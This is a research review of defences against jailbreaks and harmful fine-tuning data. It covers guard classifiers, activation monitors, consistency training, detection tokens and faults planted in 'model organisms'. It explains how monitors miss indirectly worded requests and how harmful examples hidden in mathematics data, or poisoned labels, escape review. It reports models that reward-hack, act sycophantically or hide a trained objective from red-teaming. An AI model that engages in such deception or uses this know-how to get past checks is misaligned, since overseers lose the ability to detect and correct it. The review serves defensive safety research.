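The gaps overlap because both the model and the guards respond to blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between blunt and indirect requests, without changing the text, and the share of requests the model had answered that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Better labels largely fixed the fault. After fine-tuning on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, the guard caught 89% of answered requests in a held-out set, up from 24%.

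The aligned model could probably help here too. Gemma refused 635 of the 647 blunt versions, so a developer could treat the blunt version as the clean prompt and the indirect one as the wrapped prompt. Karne didn't try this. The training data would also need harmless requests in indirect wording, or the model might learn to refuse anything phrased tentatively.

A model's activations may show that a prompt is harmful even when the model complies with it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this idea on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They set each monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals.

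The difficulty is that these readings largely followed the model's own decision. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues took prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let a be the probability that the first model's reading ranks a prompt it refused above one it answered, and let b be the same probability for the second model. Their statistic is

a + b − 1.

If both readings reflect the same judgement of the prompt, whatever raises one model's score lowers the other's. For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, the statistic is zero. If each reading follows its own model's decision, both probabilities are high and the statistic is positive.

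Activation readings taken earlier, at the end of the user's request, were mostly independent of the decision to refuse, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads activations at this point, ranked prompts by harmfulness less accurately than a simple word-frequency classifier on every model. So far, there is little evidence that activations contain a separate, reliable record of the harms a model is willing to help with.

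### Correct hints lose their influence too

Consistency training can also miss useful information in the wrapper, such as a user's correct suggestion, because it doesn't teach the student when the added text matters.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods: BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose an answer about as often when the prompt suggests it as when it doesn't. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct in 239 cases. The models replied with a letter and no reasoning.

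Every method made wrong hints less effective. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the effect, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least. The methods protected less well against five other kinds of hint.

Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions, and after training they followed both far less often. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method and model.

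A second comparison covered more hint positions but used different questions for correct and wrong hints. Correct hints lost 1.10 to 1.36 times as much influence as wrong ones, except with BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because wrong hints lost almost none. The team counted a method as selective if the ratio was at most 0.5.

How well the methods worked depended heavily on the hint's position. When the hint came first, as in training, every method removed 80 to 100% of the effect of wrong hints on the main test set. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14 to 28%. In a separate test with the hint at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow wrong hints more than before training.

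RMCT on Llama depended least on where the hint was placed. It also seemed to work across positions on Gemma, but that model had come to answer D on 54% of questions without hints. A model that always answers D will appear to resist every hint towards another letter. On a stricter count that allowed for this, RMCT removed 18% of the hint's effect when the hint came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

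The training left the mechanism behind the fault in place. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the hint to the model's answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they take without the hint, they corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors. Resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from earlier layers. This may explain why the hint's position matters, since a model that has learned to read the options as if no hint preceded them improves little when the hint comes afterwards.

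The team wrote down its predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 it scored came true. These included the predictions that every method would weaken correct hints and that the same heads would carry the remaining errors on Llama. The comparison on identical questions was exploratory, but its result is consistent across both models.

### Why the training target can't show when a hint is right

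Let p be the original model's distribution over answers y to a question x, and q the student's distribution when it also sees a hint c. BCT states the aim most directly:

q(y | x, c) = p(y | x) for every hint c.

The right-hand side doesn't contain c, so a student that meets this target perfectly gives the same answers whether the hint is right, wrong or missing. The other three methods match activations, attention or answer rates, but ignoring the hint also minimises their losses.

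Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives option B a probability of 0.30 without a hint. A user then suggests B. This user picks the right one of four options 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, so the chance of suggesting B when B is wrong is 0.20/3, or 0.067. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should rise to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.067) = 0.84.

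The consistency target stays at 0.30. Raising it would require knowing how reliable the user is, and the model's answer to the question without the hint doesn't show that. Only about 20% of the hints in the training set were correct, which is no better than guessing among four options, so ignoring them was sensible.

Gupta and colleagues tried to supply the missing information with two versions of BCT. One moved its targets towards the suggested answer, as if hints were right with a fixed probability. The other used the correct answers to repair or discard bad targets. In both, correct and wrong hints mostly regained influence together. Since the second version used labels, adding labels to the targets isn't enough by itself. Placing hints at several positions during training made BCT work on hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the protection against hints at the start.

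For jailbreaks, a good reason for the request is the closest equivalent of a correct hint. A bank's security trainer, for example, might want a sample phishing message to show staff. If the training target comes from the bare request, consistency training teaches the model to ignore the trainer's reason along with the screenwriter's. This follows from the objective, so it applies to models of any size.

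The percentages are much less transferable because the experiment used two fairly small models and contained no jailbreaks. A multiple-choice hint is factually right or wrong, but a developer must decide whether a stated reason should change the answer, usually without being able to check whether the reason is true. For a request about weapons, a developer may well want the model to ignore all such reasons. The position effect may also be weaker for jailbreaks, since Irpan and colleagues found that ACT still reduced attacks that add text at the end. A direct test would combine the same request with good and bad reasons, placed at several positions in the prompt.

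### Harmful examples inside harmless ones

Developers also need to detect harm in the data that customers supply for fine-tuning, and they can screen each example with a guard classifier. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside otherwise harmless examples of school mathematics. Two guards, Granite Guardian 3.0 and ShieldGemma, blocked far fewer of these mixed examples than of the same harmful material on its own. Each guard gives one verdict for the whole example, most of which is harmless.

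Their remedy, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), judges each token of an answer with two reference models. One is the aligned model. The other is a copy that the team deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. If the harmful copy finds a token much more likely than the aligned model does, the method reduces how much the student learns from that token. At the setting used in the experiments, the formula amounts to giving each token a weight of about

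2p₊ / (p₊ + p₋), with a maximum of 1,

where p₊ is the aligned model's probability for the token and p₋ the harmful copy's. In ordinary mathematics the two are similar. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, say, give a weight of 0.86. For a token in harmful instructions, they might be 0.01 and 0.50, and the weight falls to 0.04.

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning, as percentages. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for DR-SFT.

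| Model | Harmful examples on their own | Hidden among mathematics problems | Hidden among dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.8 / 2.1 | 42.2 / 1.3 | 77.2 / 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1 / 1.8 | 81.2 / 33.3 | 83.3 / 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5 / 3.9 | 91.5 / 42.0 | 90.0 / 75.4 |

Comparing two references, as DR-SFT does, almost solves the problem when the harmful examples stand alone, but is much less reliable when they are hidden. An and colleagues emphasise success rates of 1 to 3%, but DR-SFT reached these in only two of the nine tests with hidden examples, both on Llama 2. It still beat the three alternatives they tried in all nine tests, and its scores on the customer's task were at most 4.1 points below those from ordinary fine-tuning.

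The usual safety test can also miss the effect of hidden examples. In another experiment, the team added refusals of plain harmful requests to the training data. In one version of the test, Llama 2 answered only 1.8% of such requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but 85.5% when they came with a mathematics question. A developer who tested only the plain requests would have judged the model safe. DR-SFT reduced the 85.5% to 26.3%.

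DR-SFT needs both training signals to cover the harm. The harmful copy must have learned that kind of harm from data someone selected as harmful, and the aligned model must assign the harmful text a low probability. If either condition fails, the two models give similar probabilities and the student learns the harmful text normally. An and colleagues acknowledge this limit for kinds of harm missing from the copy's training data. The copy may still cover some harms outside its examples, because fine-tuning on a few kinds of harm tends to weaken refusals generally.

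### Low confidence and a harm token

A deployed model's own probabilities may reveal an attack. SIRL rewards confidence, but *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) treats low confidence as a warning, on the theory that a jailbreak pushes the model towards both complying and refusing. The detector puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt and measures the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. It adjusts that probability for overconfidence and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

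The table gives the error rates for AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.6% | 32.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Guanaco 13B | 44.1% | 13.2% |

The detector adds almost no computation, but these false alarm rates are far too high for blocking prompts automatically. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the Llama 2 7B version would raise about 138 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught. The harmless prompts were ordinary conversations and exercises, so the rate could be higher for harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

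Confidence is lower on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts for some models, but higher for others. Chen and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a random jailbreak looks more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without the added instruction, the score was 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but 0.17 on Vicuna 7B, which was usually more confident when answering a jailbreak. The instruction raised Vicuna's score to 0.80, but an attacker who knew the detector and had full access to the model lowered it to 0.48.

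Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, train the signal into the model. They take an unused token from its vocabulary and teach the model to produce it when an answer is harmful or about to become so. The service provider watches for this token and removes it before the user sees the answer. The loss combines both sources of training signal:

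a · KL on harmless text + b · KL on harmful text after the token − c · Σ ln π(harm token | prompt, answer so far).

The constants a, b and c weight the terms. The last term uses answers known to be harmful. The two KL terms keep the model close to a frozen copy of itself, so it learns to flag harm without otherwise changing how it writes.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested three models on 159 harmful HarmBench requests and an equal number of harmless prompts. They counted an attack as failed if the model refused or if the harm token's probability passed a threshold, which was 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. They present the results as graphs and describe the defence as nearly perfect against supplied openings and up to 16 repeated attempts. Because their measure also counts ordinary refusals as successes for the defence, it doesn't show the token's own detection rate and can't be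 compared with the figures for confidence. The sample is also small for measuring false alarms. Even if none of the 159 harmless prompts triggered one, the true rate could still be nearly 2%.

The harm token still has a clear advantage because it can appear at any point in the answer. First-token confidence depends only on the prompt, so it can't detect when a film scene turns into usable instructions halfway through. The harm token's probability also didn't decline when the harmful request came after a long harmless conversation. A version trained to place the token only at the start of the answer did about as well against most attacks, but clearly worse after an attacker had fine-tuned the model.

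The two detectors should also differ on harms that the aligned model helps with. A model that readily gives advice on illegal betting sites has no conflict to lower its confidence, so the first detector would probably let the answer through. The harm token could flag it if the harmful training answers included something similar.

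## When the labels or the reference model are wrong

If neither the labels nor the reference model covers a harm, training leaves the student as it was. A mistake in either can make the student worse, because training then rewards the wrong answer. For example, an annotator may have marked a phishing request as harmless, or the reference model may behave badly in a way its developer hasn't noticed.

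In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute studied the case of a faulty reference model. They trained known faults into open models and then trained those models for consistency. They call the faulty models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

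### Four planted faults and seven methods

The study has 108 model organisms. Each of four faults was trained into five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five training runs per model, and into two 70-billion-parameter models, with one run each.

- Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test answers. It appeared in 76.1% of test cases after the faulty training.
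- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training, here on risky financial advice. The test asked 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and 18.0% of answers were misaligned.
- A spurious correlation is an accidental pattern in the data. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive when they mentioned "ambiance", and followed this pattern 40.3% of the time.
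- Sycophancy came from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. When users later gave wrong answers, the models confirmed 77.6% of them.

Five of the seven methods, all except BCT and ACT, have the faulty model write new training answers. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability under the model. Diverse decoding produces three answers by different search procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In self-refinement, the model revises its own draft. In self-rewarding, it trains on its answer together with the score it gave that answer.

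The table covers the smaller models. Each cell shows the percentage of runs in which the fault became less common, followed by the average change in its rate in percentage points. The last row is a control without any selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44 / −2.8 | 45 / 0.0 | 28 / +2.2 | 12 / +4.2 |
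| Diverse decoding | 80 / −27.7 | 38 / +0.2 | 61 / −3.9 | 42 / −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | 44 / −2.0 | 74 / −1.4 | 36 / +2.5 | 20 / +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | 80 / −11.6 | 76 / −5.3 | 48 / +0.1 | 24 / +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | 40 / −1.5 | 68 / −1.9 | 60 / −2.7 | 24 / +6.0 |
| BCT | 95 / −48.5 | 95 / −17.5 | 70 / −13.2 | 35 / +10.0 |
| ACT | 100 / −55.2 | 95 / −17.2 | 30 / +9.5 | 10 / +18.8 |
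| Control: greedy self-training | 70 / −7.1 | 80 / −0.8 | 40 / +1.2 | 30 / −0.7 |

Over all seven methods and both sizes of model, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlations fell in half of them, as chance would predict, and sycophancy in only 25%. (These totals cover 682 runs. The paper's text says 602, apparently because it counts 80 runs for BCT and ACT together, while its appendix lists 80 for each.)

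Results varied widely from run to run. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. BCT reduced sycophancy in seven of 20 runs, which is compatible with chance. ACT reduced it in only two of 20, which is fewer than chance would explain.

BCT and ACT changed the faults most, but they may also have damaged the models. Models trained with them scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, while the other methods averaged about 52%. Such damage could explain much of the pattern, because a model that can no longer work out a trick stops hacking rewards, and one that can no longer do the arithmetic may agree with the user. The paper's ability scores are doubtful, though, since the same 482 runs average about 52% in the table by method and about 33% in the table by base model.

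### Selecting the highest-scoring answer

Self-confidence and diverse decoding generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this can make a fault worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned, and suppose the answers are drawn independently. If η never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and drawing more answers never lowers that risk. If η never rises with the score, selection never raises the risk. The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

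Suppose that half of a model's answers score high. Of these, 40% are misaligned, compared with 20% of the rest, so a random answer is misaligned 30% of the time. With three answers, the chance that at least one scores high is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The selected answer is then misaligned with probability

0.875 × 0.40 + 0.125 × 0.20 = 37.5%.

More draws would bring this closer to 40%. With the two rates swapped, selection helps:

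0.875 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 22.5%.

This result is headed "if and only if" in the paper, but the proof covers only one direction. Selection can also do harm when η dips in the middle of the range, if the very highest-scoring answers are the worst.

A developer can measure η before training by sampling answers, sorting them by score and checking what share of each tenth is misaligned. When Africa and Mani did this, most of the curves of misalignment against score were nearly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the reward hacking rate ranged only from 47% to 56%. Curves this flat imply that selection should matter little, and in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, generating a single answer reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among up to 16.

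The greedy self-training control supports this for two of the faults, reward hacking and emergent misalignment. In this control, the model writes one answer per prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and then trains on it. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with most of the selection methods. Africa and Mani conclude that much of the improvement comes from training on self-generated answers, however the method chose them. Their explanation fits the weaker methods best, because in runs matched by model and random seed, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control did, and BCT by 34.4 points more.

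Gautam and colleagues found a similar general effect of further training. Ordinary instruction tuning alone raised refusals of harmful requests from 49% to 65%. If the disputed figure of 87% for their BCT run on repeated rejection is correct, instruction tuning accounts for about 40% of that run's gain.

The control barely changed the sycophancy rate, while four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to selection and revision. But their sycophancy curves are also nearly flat, and their own proposition implies that selection should have little effect in that case. The control also always took the most likely token, while most of the other methods sampled at random, so the cause is still unclear. Self-confidence reduced sycophancy in only 12% of runs. This is a reason for caution about SIRL, which also rewards confidence, although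 SIRL uses reinforcement learning and a different measure.

When an independently trained reward model chose among the faulty model's answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Reward models normally learn from labelled comparisons, so labels may not help much if the faulty model writes all the candidate answers.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and preserves coherent ones. By this account, sycophancy is coherent because agreeing with the user is one simple habit that works on any question, whereas reward hacking is more brittle because it takes many forms. They report that the KL divergence between training answers written by an 8- and a 70-billion-parameter model was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, reward hacking rose in all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average. The paper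 proposes that larger models may hack more coherently, but the ten runs came from only two faulty models.

### Why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in aligned models

Irpan and colleagues used the same two methods and got the opposite result on sycophancy. The table compares the experiments.

| | Aligned models (Irpan and colleagues' experiment) | Models with planted sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed before training | 14 to 51%, depending on the model | 78% on average |
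| Training prompts | Multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong option | Arithmetic problems in which the user proposes an answer |
| Test | MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion | Arithmetic problems with a wrong answer from the user |
| Change after BCT | −3 to −13 points | +10 points |
| Change after ACT | −1 to −15 points | +19 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the starting models. An aligned model's answer to a clean prompt is usually free of sycophancy, so copying it helps. Their own models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports this. Averaged over the five answer-generating methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version and lowered it by 0.2 points in Meta's instruction-tuned version.

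That explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. A good answer to it would also be a good target for the wrapped prompt, in which the user proposes 14. The clean answer may have been wrong for another reason, such as damage to the model's arithmetic. The two example prompts also end with different sentences, so ACT could match little beyond the markers that close the user's turn.

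The appendix describes a version of BCT that compares next-token probabilities on text the two prompts share, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained on complete answers. They also filtered the clean answers for safety in their jailbreak experiment. A fair comparison would use one implementation on both kinds of starting model.

Training can go wrong even when the starting model is normal. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on conversations with repeated rejection, one measure of sycophancy got worse under every method they tried. The differences between methods were smaller than the noise, so the training data is a more likely cause than the choice of loss.

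### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through answers that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a version in which the teacher is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. The student trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards may name cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

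Cloud and colleagues explain this by the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step towards the teacher's outputs then also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Breaking the statistical pattern in the outputs can stop the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal.

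Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) and found that transfer depended on their size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% without one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs raised the preference above the highest value among the untreated controls, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When both the starting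 weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models, in tests with three animals. A shared starting point therefore seems to matter a great deal, even if it isn't necessary.

Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in on-policy training with a frozen teacher, much as in OPCT. They screened the text for words related to the animal. In a variant that used the forward divergence, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't end it.

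OPCT is less exposed than this suggests, because its teacher is a copy of the student and has no traits the student lacked at the start. The risk is greater when the teacher differs from the student, as with OPSA's private instruction or a separately trained safety teacher. Labelled datasets can also carry hidden traits when a model wrote the answers, though GPT-3.5's refusals in WildJailbreak should have very little effect on an unrelated student. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they don't show how easily a safety fault would pass to a student. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, faults that appear only with a trigger, passed this way.

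Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth fault but dropped it because they couldn't induce it reliably. Fewer than 20% of 25 attempts raised the preference by more than 5% over the baseline. Their appendix describes the training data as 50 examples that ask for a favourite animal and give the answer "owl". The preference is explicit in these examples, so the failure provides little evidence about transfer through hidden signals.

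### How often annotators disagree

Labels can also be unreliable, because people disagree about what is harmful. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each sampled item against a written safety rule, usually in their first language. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's machine-generated labels 88.1% of the time for plain requests, 82.8% for requests with an added attack and 72.6% for responses. Adding an attack evidently makes a request harder to label, even for people working from a written rule.

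Two annotators can also apply different thresholds. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 exchanges in a sample as harmful and the other marked 103, so they disagreed about at least 58. A judge model marked 163, and its labels matched the first annotator's more closely than the second annotator's did. A developer who trained on the model's labels would adopt one person's threshold without having chosen it.

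Raw agreement can look high by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55 for annotators who labelled prompts that a strong guard classifier had misclassified. If two people each mark half of the items as harmful, they agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on 77.5%. These prompts were borderline by design, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher. In *IndicSafe* (2026), kappa between people and GPT-4o was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

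*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The paper estimates that new human annotators would change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels, but the estimate is extrapolated from disagreement between models, not measured between people.

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers discussed and extended their definitions before independently labelling 1,000 responses. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.91 and 0.95. However, colleagues who have just agreed on definitions may share blind spots, so high agreement shows that they applied a standard consistently but not that the standard was right.

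### What wrong labels do to a defence

*Paved with True Intents* also measured the effect of relabelling prompts from WildGuard's data. The new annotators reversed the harmful-or-harmless label on 27.5% of them. Training on the same prompts with the new labels instead of the old ones raised the average F1 score only from 0.800 to 0.811.

The gain is probably small because random labelling errors partly cancel out. Suppose annotators mislabel a random tenth of phishing requests as harmless. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to give such requests a harm probability of about 0.9, so it still flags all of them at a threshold of 0.5. A chat model trained on answers that follow those labels would do worse, because it would learn to comply about one time in ten.

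Systematic labelling errors don't cancel out. If annotators mark phishing requests as harmless whenever they are framed as fiction, the classifier learns to allow phishing requests presented as film scenes, and more data from the same annotators reinforces the error.

Deliberate poisoning is harder to catch than either kind of honest mistake, because an attacker can choose a pattern that ordinary tests don't contain. Suppose someone mislabelled 100 of WildGuard's 86,759 training items, choosing ones that shared a rare feature. A random check of 500 items, the number people reviewed for WildGuard, would miss all 100 about 56% of the time. Even if a reviewer found one, it would look like an ordinary mistake. The relabelling experiment measured honest disagreement, not sabotage, so this calculation shows only how easily such items could escape notice.

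An and colleagues hid harmful examples in mathematics exercises and showed that planted data can do real damage, but they attacked a customer's fine-tuning data, not the labels behind a defence. Africa and Mani point out that an attacker could also use consistency training itself to entrench a planted fault. They consider this risk modest because the attacker would first have to plant the fault by training the model on bad data.

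### Finding and correcting each kind of mistake

A developer who suspects errors in a labelled dataset can read it. A second group of annotators can relabel a sample, and outsiders can search published data for patterns, as in the audit of WildGuard's refusals. The new annotators need to differ from the first group, or they may repeat its systematic errors. To correct a mistake, the developer has to change the items or the labelling rule and retrain. Datasets built on the old labels, such as GLiGuard's, need correcting too.

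To find a reference model's mistakes, the developer has to provoke them with test prompts, and the model may behave well during the test. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to please reward models and hide that it was doing so, and automated red-teaming failed to reveal the objective. Traits acquired through subliminal learning may leave clearer traces. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without access to the training data. Other researchers have recovered a teacher's trait from the data the teacher generated.

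Africa and Mani recommend testing for faults both before and after consistency training, on a model of the size the developer will deploy. On StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful help, their faulty models averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. (In one passage of the appendix, they describe higher scores as safer, which contradicts the figure's caption.) The choice of test also matters, because a developer who checked only for reward hacking could have missed this increase.

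Correcting a reference model usually requires an outside signal, because a reference that complies with the plain request gives the student nothing to learn from. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy first, through supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods normally use labels. Once the reference is corrected, targets freshly sampled from it automatically reflect the correction.

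Each signal can also help find mistakes in the other. *Paved with True Intents* relabelled prompts where a guard's verdict conflicted with the existing label, and more than a quarter of those labels changed. A developer could compare an aligned model's refusals with the labels in the same way and send the conflicts to annotators. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that both signals share, and Karne's comparison of guards with the model they monitored suggests there are many.
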